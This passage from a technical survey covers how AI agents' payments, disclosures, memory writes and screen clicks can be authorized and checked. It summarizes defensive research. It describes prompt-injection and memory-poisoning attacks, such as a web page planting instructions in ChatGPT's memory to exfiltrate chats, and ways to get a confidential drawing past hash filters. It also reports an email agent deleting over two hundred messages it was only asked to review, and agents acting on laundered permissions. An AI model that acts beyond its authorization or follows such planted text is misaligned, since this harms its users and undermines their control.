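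The models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of test requests but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. All 40 unsafe drafts were requests to create something, often for a larger amount than the user had named. Stricter rules for handling the limits would have removed all 40 but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15, and Zhu and Wang wrote those rules after seeing the failures. Stronger models would probably write better certificates, though a vague request such as "send the supplier whatever they need" gives even a perfect model little information.

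### A permit for the drawing

The plant needs both checks before it sends the drawing. The user must have asked for it to go out, and the supplier must be allowed to read everything that shaped the message. A permit that records both could look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "mail.send",
  "content": "sha256:4e7a...",
  "recipients": ["sales@pumps.example"],
  "purpose": "quote for DP-200 replacement",
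  "request_hash": "sha256:b80c...",
  "sources": [
    { "id": "drawing-311", "version": 4,
      "readers": ["plant", "supplier"] }
  ],
  "policy": "export-12",
  "expires": "2026-09-14T08:10:00Z"
}
```

The content digest must cover the subject, the text and every attachment, or the agent could add a paragraph from the maintenance report without invalidating the permit. The recipients should be the individual people who will receive the message, so the mail gateway has to expand mailing lists before the check. The purpose connects the message to the user's request, and the request's hash lets an auditor find the original words.

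A hash works well for allowing one exact message, but it is nearly useless for preventing leaks. If the plant blocks attachments whose hashes match those of its confidential files, saving a drawing in another format changes its hash and gets it past the check. The agent could also describe the drawing in words, giving the pipe diameters and the position of each valve, and nothing would match. Filters that look for suspicious phrases have a similar weakness. The drawing's label still applies to the description, because the agent wrote it after reading the drawing. That protection fails if the agent reads the drawing through one interface and sends the description through another that doesn't share the labels.

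If the decision point refuses, the message stays at the plant and the supplier waits. The agent can use a redacted drawing or ask for a release, and a person can always send the drawing by hand. The agent shouldn't be able to get past the refusal by rewording the message, because the label depends on what the agent has read, so a new draft in the same context has the same label.

Once the supplier has the drawing, no system described here can control it. *Agent libOS* explicitly excludes control of the recipient after delivery, and discarding one of APPA's branches doesn't retrieve anything the branch has already sent. The plant could instead send a link to a file on its own server. This would move the consequence boundary to the supplier's first download, and the plant could withdraw the file until then. After the download, withdrawing the link would only stop further downloads. Unlike a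 leaked password, which stops working once the plant changes it, a leaked drawing stays accurate until somebody rebuilds the pipework.

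## Payments

A payment is easier to describe than a disclosure. The payee, amount, currency and invoice fit into a few fields, so an action digest can cover nearly everything that matters. The difficulties lie outside those fields. Many payments draw on the same budget. The bank, the supplier and the card network each make their own decisions and have no reason to trust the plant's. A payment also isn't final when the agent confirms it, because the money settles later and somebody may still dispute the charge.

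### Two payments and one budget

Suppose the plant has a daily budget of 10,000 euros and has spent nothing today. Two agents request payments at the same moment, one for 6,000 euros for the pump and the other for 6,000 euros for spare parts.

| Step | Read-only check | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Pump payment | Finds 10,000 available and passes | Finds 10,000 available, reserves 6,000 and passes |
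| Spare parts payment | Also finds 10,000 available and passes | Finds 4,000 available and fails |
| Money sent | 12,000 | 6,000 |

Both read-only checks are correct when they run, since no money has left yet. Checking again just before sending narrows the gap without closing it. To close it, the budget store has to apply this rule:

$$S + R + a \le B$$

S is the money already spent, R is the money reserved for payments in progress, a is the new payment, and B is the budget. The store must make the comparison and add a to R in one atomic step, so that no other request can read the budget in between. AADP requires this kind of reservation before it issues a permit.

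When the bank reports success, a moves from R to S. When the payment has definitely failed, a leaves R. If the outcome is unknown, a should stay in R, because the money may be gone. Reserving money occasionally causes a needless refusal. For example, if the pump payment fails after its reservation has blocked the payment for spare parts, the parts arrive late even though the budget could have covered them.

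### A purchase with the manager present

A reservation works because the plant owns the ledger, but other companies can't see that ledger or rely on it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, instead gives them signed authorizations, called mandates, that they can check.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the first version, in which an Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate fixed the goods and the price, and a Payment Mandate authorized the payment. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and has a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, which sets limits much as the old Intent Mandate did, or closed, which authorizes a single exact transaction. The closed Checkout Mandate therefore serves the same purpose as the old Cart Mandate.

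AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface", the screen on which the user approves. A language model may run any of them except the trusted surface. If the plant manager is present, buying the pump by card works like this:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the supplier signs a checkout for one pump at 6,000 euros.
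2. The agent picks a card from the credential provider and drafts both closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the manager, obtains approval and signs them.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
6. The processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
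7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the supplier's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart. AP2 can plug into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), where the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

The consequence boundary lies outside the plant, because the credential provider, the supplier, the processor and the card's issuer can each still stop the payment after the manager signs. They check signatures themselves, so they don't need to trust the plant's decision point, and an AADP permit wouldn't affect their decisions.

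### A purchase in the manager's absence

Now suppose the pump is out of stock, and the manager wants the agent to buy it whenever it returns, for at most 6,500 euros, by Friday. The manager approves open mandates and leaves. A simplified open Payment Mandate could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 650000 },
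    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "pump-supplier",
                    "name": "Pump Supplier" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "exp": 1789754400
}
```

The reference ties this mandate to the open Checkout Mandate, which lists the acceptable pumps. The mandate includes the agent's public key so that a thief can't use a copied mandate. When the pump is back in stock, the supplier signs a checkout, and the agent closes both mandates with its key. It then presents each closed mandate with its open parent. The credential provider checks the payment limits, and the supplier checks the goods.

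A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed, but the purchase can still go ahead. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the supplier or credential provider can return the error "unresolved_constraint", which brings the manager back to approve the closed mandates directly.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, so 650000 means 6,500 euros, but the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, and the example for the separate budget constraint is 1000.00. If a verifier read the cents in the plant's mandate as euros, it would accept a payment a hundred times too large.

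AP2 first supported cards, and real-time bank transfers are on its roadmap. The plant's bank can check its own customer's instructions, but AP2 doesn't yet have an established flow for an ordinary transfer.

### Who keeps the running total?

An agent that restocks chlorine every month needs a mandate it can reuse. AP2 allows this through a recurrence constraint, which limits how often the agent may pay, and a budget constraint, which limits the total. The verifier adds the new amount to earlier spending under the mandate, checks the sum against the maximum, and updates the total if it approves the payment. AP2 describes the check and the update as separate steps and doesn't require them to be atomic. A careless implementation could therefore let two simultaneous payments both pass the check and together exceed the budget, the same race as between the pump and the spare parts.

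Even an atomic check covers only the spending its operator can see. One mandate can allow several payment instruments, and if two credential providers keep separate totals, each might approve 6,000 euros against the same 10,000-euro budget. Each total also covers only one mandate, so if the manager signs two open mandates with budgets of 6,500 euros each, neither total includes spending under the other. The plant therefore needs its own ledger, and its agent should reserve money there before closing any mandate.

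For one-off purchases, AP2 relies first on the shopping agent, which must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it receives a receipt showing that the first was rejected. This duty falls on the agent's non-deterministic part, which a prompt injection could mislead. AP2 mentions having ordinary code check each mandate before signing, but only as one way to implement the rule. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. Replay was already a known weakness of the first version. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that a mandate carries a signature, a key binding and an expiry date, much like an OAuth token, but that agents use it outside any continuing user session. None of those three features can show whether a mandate has already been used.

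EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework in 2026 that addresses the shared total. It proposes "Intent Services", through which companies could register and look up what a consumer has authorized, including the state of recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. EMVCo presents this as a common point of coordination that would complement signed records. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and isn't yet a specification. It seems to be the right addition for budgets, because a signed record can't show what happened after it was signed.

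### FIDO, Verifiable Intent and x402

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. One FIDO working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents, and another covers how users delegate actions to agents in general. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April that the payments group would review and develop the contributions further, so the donation alone didn't make AP2 a FIDO standard.

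Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record that links a consumer's identity, the instruction to the agent and the resulting purchase. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but isn't limited to it. Each company receives only the details it needs, so a card issuer handling a dispute wouldn't have to see everything the consumer told the agent. If the consumer is absent, the merchant still decides whether to ask for another confirmation, and can use the record to make that decision.

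x402 is mainly a way of paying. It uses the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment, typically in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The signature authorizes one transfer, much as a closed Payment Mandate does, but it can't show that the owner of the money wanted the purchase. Whatever software controls the signing key has to settle that first. AP2 provides a sample that combines the two, with mandates for the authorization and x402 for the payment.

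PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. AP2's designers suggest that their mandate model could later cover actions other than payments, but new types of mandate would still need their own constraints and someone able to evaluate them.

### When the response gets lost

At ten o'clock, the plant's agent sent 6,000 euros and lost the confirmation. AP2's rule about receipts forbids it to sign a second mandate. Obeying the rule prevents a double payment but doesn't establish whether the supplier has the money. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) sets out a procedure for finding out and recovering. It aims for "one effect or certified no effect" for each approved action.

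The user first signs a manifest that lists the exact actions allowed. AID-Guard then takes each action through four steps:

1. It ties the agent's proposal to the user's approval.
2. It reserves one use and issues a single-use permit.
3. It claims the permit at the component that holds the payment credentials.
4. It checks the exact request and the provider's current state again, and submits the payment.

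Before contacting an outside provider, it stores a record of the attempt. If the manager revokes the approval before then, no request is sent. A later revocation can't recall a request already sent.

If the response never arrives, AID-Guard keeps the 6,000 euros reserved and queries the provider about the original payment. If the provider has a completed payment, AID-Guard records that result and stops. It can also resend the same request under the same idempotency key, and the provider will return the stored result. If someone has changed the account number in the meantime, the provider rejects the key.

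The dangerous case is when the provider has no record of a payment, because the original request may only be delayed. If the agent tries again with a new key, the provider sees two unrelated payments and may execute both. AID-Guard therefore requires the provider to permanently cancel the first request so that it can't take effect if it arrives late, a block that Tong and colleagues call a delivery fence. AID-Guard may release the money or transfer the reservation to one replacement payment only when the fence is in place and there is proof that no payment occurred.

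The replacement inherits the original reservation, so the budget counts the 6,000 euros once. If $E_R(r)$ is the set of payments made under reservation r, then

$$|E_R(r)| \le 1$$

however often the payment gets retried or replaced. This holds only if every route to the provider passes through AID-Guard and the provider supports these operations. If the provider can't cancel a request for good or give a final answer about it, the money stays reserved and the agent may neither retry nor replace the payment. An operator then has to resolve the matter with the provider. That can block an honest purchase for days, but AADP's rule of releasing the money when a permit expires could let the plant overspend.

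### What the tests covered

Tong and colleagues tested these rules against Stripe, a payment company, and Resend, an email service. They used Stripe's test mode, so no real money moved.

| Situation | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe: valid, repeated, conflicting and unauthenticated requests, among others | 210 | All matched the expected outcome |
| Stripe: cancel a payment, then send a replacement | 30 | The old payment couldn't go through, and one new one did |
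| Stripe: confirm and cancel at the same time | 30 | The cancellation won every time |
| Stripe: crash after cancelling, before recording the fence | 10 | The system looked up the cancellation, then allowed one replacement |
| Resend: cancel a scheduled email, then send a replacement | 10 | One email arrived |

No duplicates appeared. But the cancellation won all 30 races, so the tests never covered a confirmation that gets through just as recovery begins. Separate tests covered successful payments and lost responses without that race. When the researchers removed AID-Guard's own fence in another experiment, there was still no duplicate, because the provider's controls prevented one. The tests show that the procedure worked with these providers, but not how much the fence contributed. Resend also keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, which limits how long its protection lasts.

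The AID-Guard prototype is slow. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without the protection. Recovery took about 10 seconds on average after a lost response, and 14.5 seconds when AID-Guard had to certify that nothing had happened. A shopper at a checkout might notice these delays, but a supplier waiting for an invoice to clear hardly would.

On AgentDojo, requiring each call to match an exact, single-use manifest cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 41 to 20 of 48, and by Qwen3 Max from 42 to 25. Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent used a permitted function with slightly different arguments. In a later run, a looser manifest that allowed some variation and up to three uses raised the models' scores from 12 to 22 and from 17 to 26, and still no attack succeeded. When the researchers submitted 44 attacks directly,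 as a fully compromised agent might, AID-Guard blocked all of them and accepted all 44 matching legitimate requests.

Those manifests came from the benchmark's reference answers. A real user would have to approve the right manifest first, and AID-Guard does not infer what the user wants.

### A valid signature on a bad order

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) shows how that first approval can go wrong in AP2. A user wants one camera for at most 50 dollars. An earlier software update has loosened the rule a checking agent uses to spot departures from the request. The merchant's catalogue contains a claim that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of headroom, and the merchant's quote leaves out the payee. The shopping agent drafts an open mandate with an 80-dollar maximum and no restriction on the payee. The user sees no warning, accepts the explanation for the higher limit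 and approves the mandate.

The merchant later charges 80 dollars for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the price is within the signed limit. EBL-Core's transfer profile has the same weakness because it also takes the user's stated intent as given.

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be.

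AP2's designers anticipate part of this criticism. They assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every language model as a potential attacker. They argue that the constraints limit the damage even if the agent chooses badly. This works if the user signed for 50 dollars and the merchant tries to charge 80, but it doesn't help if the attacker influences the constraint itself.

Aviv and colleagues would have ordinary code outside the model compare the mandate with the user's original limit. A merchant could report a fee in its text, but that text could never justify a higher maximum. The trusted surface would display "at most 80 dollars" instead of a vague range and flag a missing payee restriction. It would refuse to sign a mandate with either the higher maximum or the missing restriction unless the user explicitly consented. These checks should stop the camera fraud, but they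 depend on capturing the original limit correctly, which is easy for "at most 50 dollars" and harder for "something reasonable".

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the limits the user set.

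A shop that required an AP2 mandate could have refused the order, since the user never signed one. Disputes are harder to resolve when there is a valid mandate but the user still didn't want the purchase, as with the camera. AP2's mandates and receipts can then show what the user and each company saw, but AP2 leaves it to others to resolve the dispute and decide who bears the loss. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that payment networks can use to develop liability rules.

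The mandate may be incomplete evidence. On an online marketplace, it may name only the marketplace, while a hidden seller set the price and shipped the goods. Aviv and colleagues also cite Hu and Rong's finding that no protocol fully ensures both the integrity of the authorization and accountability for the settlement.

Luitel proposes linking the user, the agent and the task in one signed record, with limits the user has approved in a structured form. Each company would check those limits before acting and keep records that reveal later changes. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Better records would settle more disputes about facts, but when the facts are clear and the agent misunderstood, someone must still decide whether the customer, the merchant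 or the agent's provider should pay.

### Getting the money back

If a decision point refuses the pump payment, the money stays in the account and the manager can pay by hand. Once a provider has executed the payment, the plant might get its money back in several ways, which depend on different people.

A refund is a new payment from the supplier. The plant can request it but can't authorize it.

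A chargeback reverses a payment under card rules. The cardholder disputes the charge with the bank that issued the card, and that bank can claim the money back through the network without the merchant's consent. A signed mandate could matter most when the merchant contests the claim, as it may do. If the plant had paid by card, the supplier could produce the manager's signed Checkout Mandate as evidence that the plant ordered the pump.

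Settlement is the transfer of money between financial institutions, and it often happens after the agent has received its confirmation. It becomes final when the payment system's rules no longer allow anyone to revoke the transfer. A card payment can still lead to a chargeback after settlement is final, because the chargeback creates a new claim in the opposite direction. Bank transfers and x402 payments in digital currency generally carry no chargeback right, so once they are final, the plant would usually depend on the recipient's cooperation or a court to recover the money.

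An agent's policy should therefore depend on how the plant pays as well as how much. A 6,000-euro card payment and a 6,000-euro instant transfer use the same amount of the budget, but a mistake in the transfer is much harder to correct. The ledger also needs a rule for pending refunds. If the supplier promises to refund the 6,000 euros, the decision point shouldn't let the agent spend them again until they arrive.

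## Memory writes

When the plant's agent pays for the pump, it also saves a note of the supplier's bank details for next time. When another invoice arrives a month later, the agent finds the note and sends money to whatever account it contains. Yet a policy author using AADP would probably put saving the note at tier 1, where reversible actions run automatically, because saving it moves no money, sends no data out of the plant, and anyone can delete the note later.

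### What agents store

Memory can come from users, documents, tool outputs, feedback or other agents, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains. Agents keep facts, preferences, summaries of old conversations and lessons from failed attempts. When a later task seems related, the memory system looks for the closest matches and the host adds them to the model's prompt. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that applications usually pass on only the text of a memory, leaving its date and status in the database.

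In September 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* demonstrated how a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In every later conversation, the macOS app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out, but web pages could still plant memories. In 2025, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* described planting them through comment sections on news sites and blogs.

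ChatGPT's original memory feature saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025 and upgraded in 2026, that builds memory from many past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail. There may therefore no longer be a single moment when someone could approve or refuse a write. Users can review a summary of the memory, though it may omit details. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents an optional setting that restricts how data can leave ChatGPT, for example by limiting browsing to cached pages.

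### When a note becomes a permission

Memory can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its software compressed a long conversation. It deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) cite this case in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* and ask how often ordinary memory-keeping makes a forbidden action look permitted, and whether agents then take it.

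The benchmark EAL-Bench covers purchasing, cybersecurity response and securities trading. One model, the writer, reads an organization's messages and maintains a memory of the permissions in force. Another, the executor, receives that memory and a request, but not the messages. A hidden ledger replays every valid grant, change and revocation to determine which actions are actually authorized. Requests come in pairs that differ in one field, such as the amount, and the ledger permits only one request in each pair.

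In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor for up to 6,000 dollars, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing system later lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies that category into the permission, and the executor orders 6,000 dollars' worth of refreshments.

Let S be the true state of permissions, M the memory and a the requested action. False authority exists when

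$$A(S,a)=0 \ \wedge\ A_M(M,a)=1$$

A is 1 if the ledger authorizes the action, and A_M is 1 if the memory does. Code can check both values before the executor acts if the memory is "typed", meaning it stores permissions in fixed fields.

The seven writers were Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen-Plus, Inkling and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The executors were GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both handled every request correctly when given a correct memory. The table shows the percentage of unauthorized requests the executors carried out.

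| How the writer kept its memory | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Typed, written once from the full history | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Free text, updated in steps | 16.5 | 6.1 | 22.0 |
| Typed, updated in steps | 26.6 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| Typed, updated in steps and rebuilt every three steps | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

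A writer that updates memory in steps works only from its previous memory and the newest messages, so an early mistake tends to stay. Rebuilding the memory from the full history helps, but the writer then has to read up to three times as much input, and the next update can bring the error back.

Cerruti and colleagues replayed 390 trials in which the memory contained false authority, to test whether memory caused the unauthorized actions. The executors took the forbidden action in 386 of them. When the memory was correct and everything else stayed the same, they took it once. Switching executors changed the overall rates by less than one percentage point, so a more obedient executor would help little.

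In purchasing and finance, false authority usually arose when a colleague or a status message repeated an old permission. In a set of generated purchasing histories, it appeared for 0.5% of unauthorized requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. Writers also misread the agent's own log. After an executor referred an unauthorized $5,700 coffee order to a person, the writer took the log entry for that referral as approval and created a permission for exactly that order.

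A permission has an issuer, a scope and often an end date. A note about it can omit all three and still be mistaken for permission to act. The next model to read the note can't recover the missing details, and its own summary may sound even more certain. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) mentions a user of the coding agent Codex who reported a summary that had recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorization.

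Most cybersecurity failures instead occurred when the memory system rejected the writer's new list of permissions as too long or malformed, leaving the old permissions active. In a smaller test, doubling the memory's capacity cut unauthorized actions from 12.5% to 1.6%. Failing closed is therefore more complicated than rejecting every invalid write. Refusing to save a preference does little harm, but refusing to save a revocation leaves the agent with authority it should have lost. If a revocation can't be saved, the system should suspend the old permission until someone has resolved the problem.

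The histories are synthetic, with unusually clear approvals, and the executor always received the whole memory. The results are therefore better evidence of how the failure works than of how often companies will encounter it.

### Three places to check

Suppose the supplier emails on 14 September that it is changing banks and that customers should use a temporary account until 30 September. The plant manager confirms this by phone and approves the 6,000-euro pump payment. The agent saves "Pump supplier: pay into account ending 4471". On 14 October, a 900-euro invoice for gaskets arrives, and the agent takes the account number from memory.

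| When the check runs | What it can ask | What happens to the gasket payment |
|---|---|---|
| At writing | Is the email genuine, and may the agent save this? | Both answers were yes in September, so the payment goes out |
| At reading | Is the note still valid? | The system withholds the note if it kept the end date |
| At use | Does anything behind this note authorize this payment? | The manager has to approve the account again |

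A write-time check fails here even though it correctly assesses the information it has. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that this information is limited to the proposed note, its source and the current memory. The check therefore can't take later fragments or tasks into account. The same note might be used to answer a question about the supplier or to send that supplier 50,000 euros. Even if the manager approved the write, it would be unclear which of these uses the manager had agreed to.

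In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a very similar example, in which an attacker plants a temporary payment instruction and the agent saves it without its end date. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content entered memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it went on to cause the intended harm. The biggest drop came after recall, when some agents retrieved the malicious content but didn't follow it. The test gave every attack a route into the agent's work and a later task likely to trigger it, so these rates aren't estimates of everyday risk.

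The system still has to record where a note came from when it saves the note. This follows from Louck's proof, cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, that neither a note's content nor its lineage is a sound defence once an agent can launder the note's origin, for instance by summarizing it.

Checking notes when they are read can catch those that have become invalid since they were written. Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked nine models to act in nine situations. Graphiti, and mem0 with its normal expiry filter switched off, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the current one. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Filtering out revoked notes reduced this to zero, whereas telling the models to ignore superseded facts only reduced it to 37.2%. The models had no way to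 tell which policy was old. A provenance check wouldn't have helped either, because both policies came from the organization.

The filter works only if the old policy is marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, three of the systems never added that mark. Shen and colleagues' guard looks for contradictions instead, but an early version inferred which note was newer from the order of the search results. On one system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When the corrected guard can't determine which note is newer, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

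A valid note may still be too weak to support a payment, and only a check at use can take that into account. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, rank sources from unknown and external up to user-confirmed and system. For each claim q in a note, with supporting observations supp(q), their rule is:

$$\mathrm{auth}(q) \preceq \min\{\mathrm{auth}(o) : o \in \mathrm{supp}(q)\}$$

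A claim can have no more authority than its least trusted source, even after a model rewrites it, unless the platform has recorded an explicit exception. Before a tool call, the gate traces each important argument, such as an account number, to the notes it came from. External material can be enough for a search, but a purchase requires information the user has confirmed.

Without a defence, 93.3% of attacks succeeded on one synthetic set whose memories Qwen2.5-14B had rewritten. No unauthorized high-risk action passed the gate in any test. The gate's result depends on the platform's labels being correct, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so it mainly confirms that the gate follows its rule. The result without a defence is more informative because it shows how readily a web page's suggestion can come to look like the user's own habit.

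### What to store with the note

For the gate to work, the plant's memory has to contain more than the sentence about the account:

```json
{
  "text": "Pump supplier: pay into account ending 4471",
  "origin": "external",
  "derived_from": ["mail-2087"],
  "valid_until": "2026-09-30",
  "authorization": "approval-552",
  "status": "current"
}
```

The note's origin still marks it as external even if a summary later calls the account "our usual one". Because the note has an expiry date, the memory system can withhold it in October even if the supplier doesn't send another email.

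The pointer to the original authorization matters if the gasket invoice arrives earlier, on 28 September. The note is still valid then, and the manager did confirm the account, but approval-552 covers only one payment of 6,000 euros for the pump. The decision point looks up the approval in its own records and, because it doesn't cover gaskets, refers the payment to the manager. The note helps locate an authorization but doesn't replace it, and the payment still needs its own commit-time check.

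Provenance works poorly without this lookup. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept only permissions whose every cited source had the power to grant them. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter discarded genuine permissions that also cited a coworker without that power. It also kept some permissions that cited the right person but got the scope wrong or had since lapsed.

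Software outside the model has to fill in these fields, as with the labels on outgoing data. A general protocol would also need a field in the payment request for the identifiers of the notes it was based on, again supplied by the memory system. A simpler option for bank details is to keep a list of verified accounts, like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's test, and store only the supplier's name in memory. A bad note could then send money to the wrong approved supplier, but not to an account outside the list.

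### Undoing a write

Suppose the plant discovers in November that the note is wrong. By then the agent has used it in a monthly summary of suppliers, a template for ordering gaskets and a message that another agent saved. Deleting the original note leaves all three in place. ChatGPT users face a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI tells them to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps.

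*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes first taking everything derived from the bad note out of service. The system then rebuilds what it can from still-valid material, tests each replacement, and returns an item to use only if everything it depends on is sound. The plant would get its summary back without the account number, while the gasket template would wait until someone confirmed a new account.

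After a deletion, correction or change of tools, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected material available. MemoRepair left none because it withdraws all affected material before restoring any, though this depends on a complete record of what influenced what. After deletions, however, it restored only 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, so most of that memory was lost.

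The record is unlikely to be complete. *MemShift* (2026) reports that a log of what an agent read only approximates what its later notes depend on. If the other agent saved the account from an ordinary message, nothing may connect its copy to the original. A system can also delete too much. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) warns that removing one message may mean deleting a whole summary that used it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep all the required harmless memory.

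Knowing a note's source helps recovery more than inspecting its text. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven recovery procedures on a scale where doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Deleting notes from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a false but plausible fact contains nothing suspicious.

There are good reasons not to erase a bad note. *MutMem* (2026) keeps and labels poisoned passages so that investigators can study the attack or correct a false alarm. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) keeps replaced values so that a mistaken update can be reversed. But the results from Graphiti and mem0 show that keeping old notes is dangerous if the software doesn't filter them at every read.

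Repairing the memory won't bring back the 900 euros. To ask the recipients for refunds, the plant needs a list of every payment that relied on the note, and it can produce one only if the decision point recorded the note's identifier with each permit.

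## Computer use

A decision point can record which memory note a payment relied on only if it receives a request it can recognize as a payment. An agent that works through a screen produces clicks and keystrokes instead. Suppose the plant's agent is ordering gaskets on the supplier's website, and its next action is a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top. The same click could open a size chart on one page and place a 900-euro order on the next.

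*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts clicks with a tool for sending email, whose name and arguments make its purpose clear. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under it. A digest of the coordinates would be the same whatever the click did. A policy that allowed any click would be as broad as one that allowed a shell.

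### Choosing a target and finding it

An agent takes two steps to produce a click, as Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues explain in *Secure-CUA* (2026). It chooses an action, such as copying a customer's review into a shop's Description field, and then finds that field on the screen, a step called grounding. Text in the review could lead the agent to choose the Title field instead. A misleading advertisement could also make the agent click inside the Title field after it correctly chose Description. A checker that received only the agent's stated choice would miss the misplaced click.

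Pages can also change while the model is working. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reports that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page between looking at it and clicking, so the gasket page could load a new button where the agent has already chosen to click. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes checking a picture of the click target separately from the agent's reasoning. This helps with misreadings, but a model still does the classification.

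### Translating clicks into effects

Another approach is to work out which function the click will trigger. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, an operating-system service that looks up the click's coordinates in the GUI tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen. It then finds the element at those coordinates and the function behind it. CSAgent also treats commands and API calls as functions, so one policy layer covers them as well as clicks.

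The policy for a function depends on what the user wants. If the user asked for a cleanup, the agent may delete only old files in temporary folders. If the user asked it to delete a particular file, the request must name that file. A language model extracts this intent from the user's request, but fixed rules determine whether the action is allowed.

To prepare the policies, a language model searches an app's source code for event handlers, the code that runs when someone presses a button. Other software then traces everything each handler calls. This works for apps whose developers take part, but the plant doesn't have the source code for its supplier's website.

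Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks overall. This figure comes from a geometric mean of results on three benchmarks, which gives extra weight to the best result. Attacks succeeded 1.97% of the time on AgentDojo, 0.11% on AgentBench and 1.21% on AndroidWorld, the only benchmark with a graphical interface. The AndroidWorld cases paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them, so they don't test CSAgent against an attacker who adapts to it. CSAgent added 6.83% to the running time on average, but 48% on AgentDojo. It also reduced task completion by an average of 9.33%.

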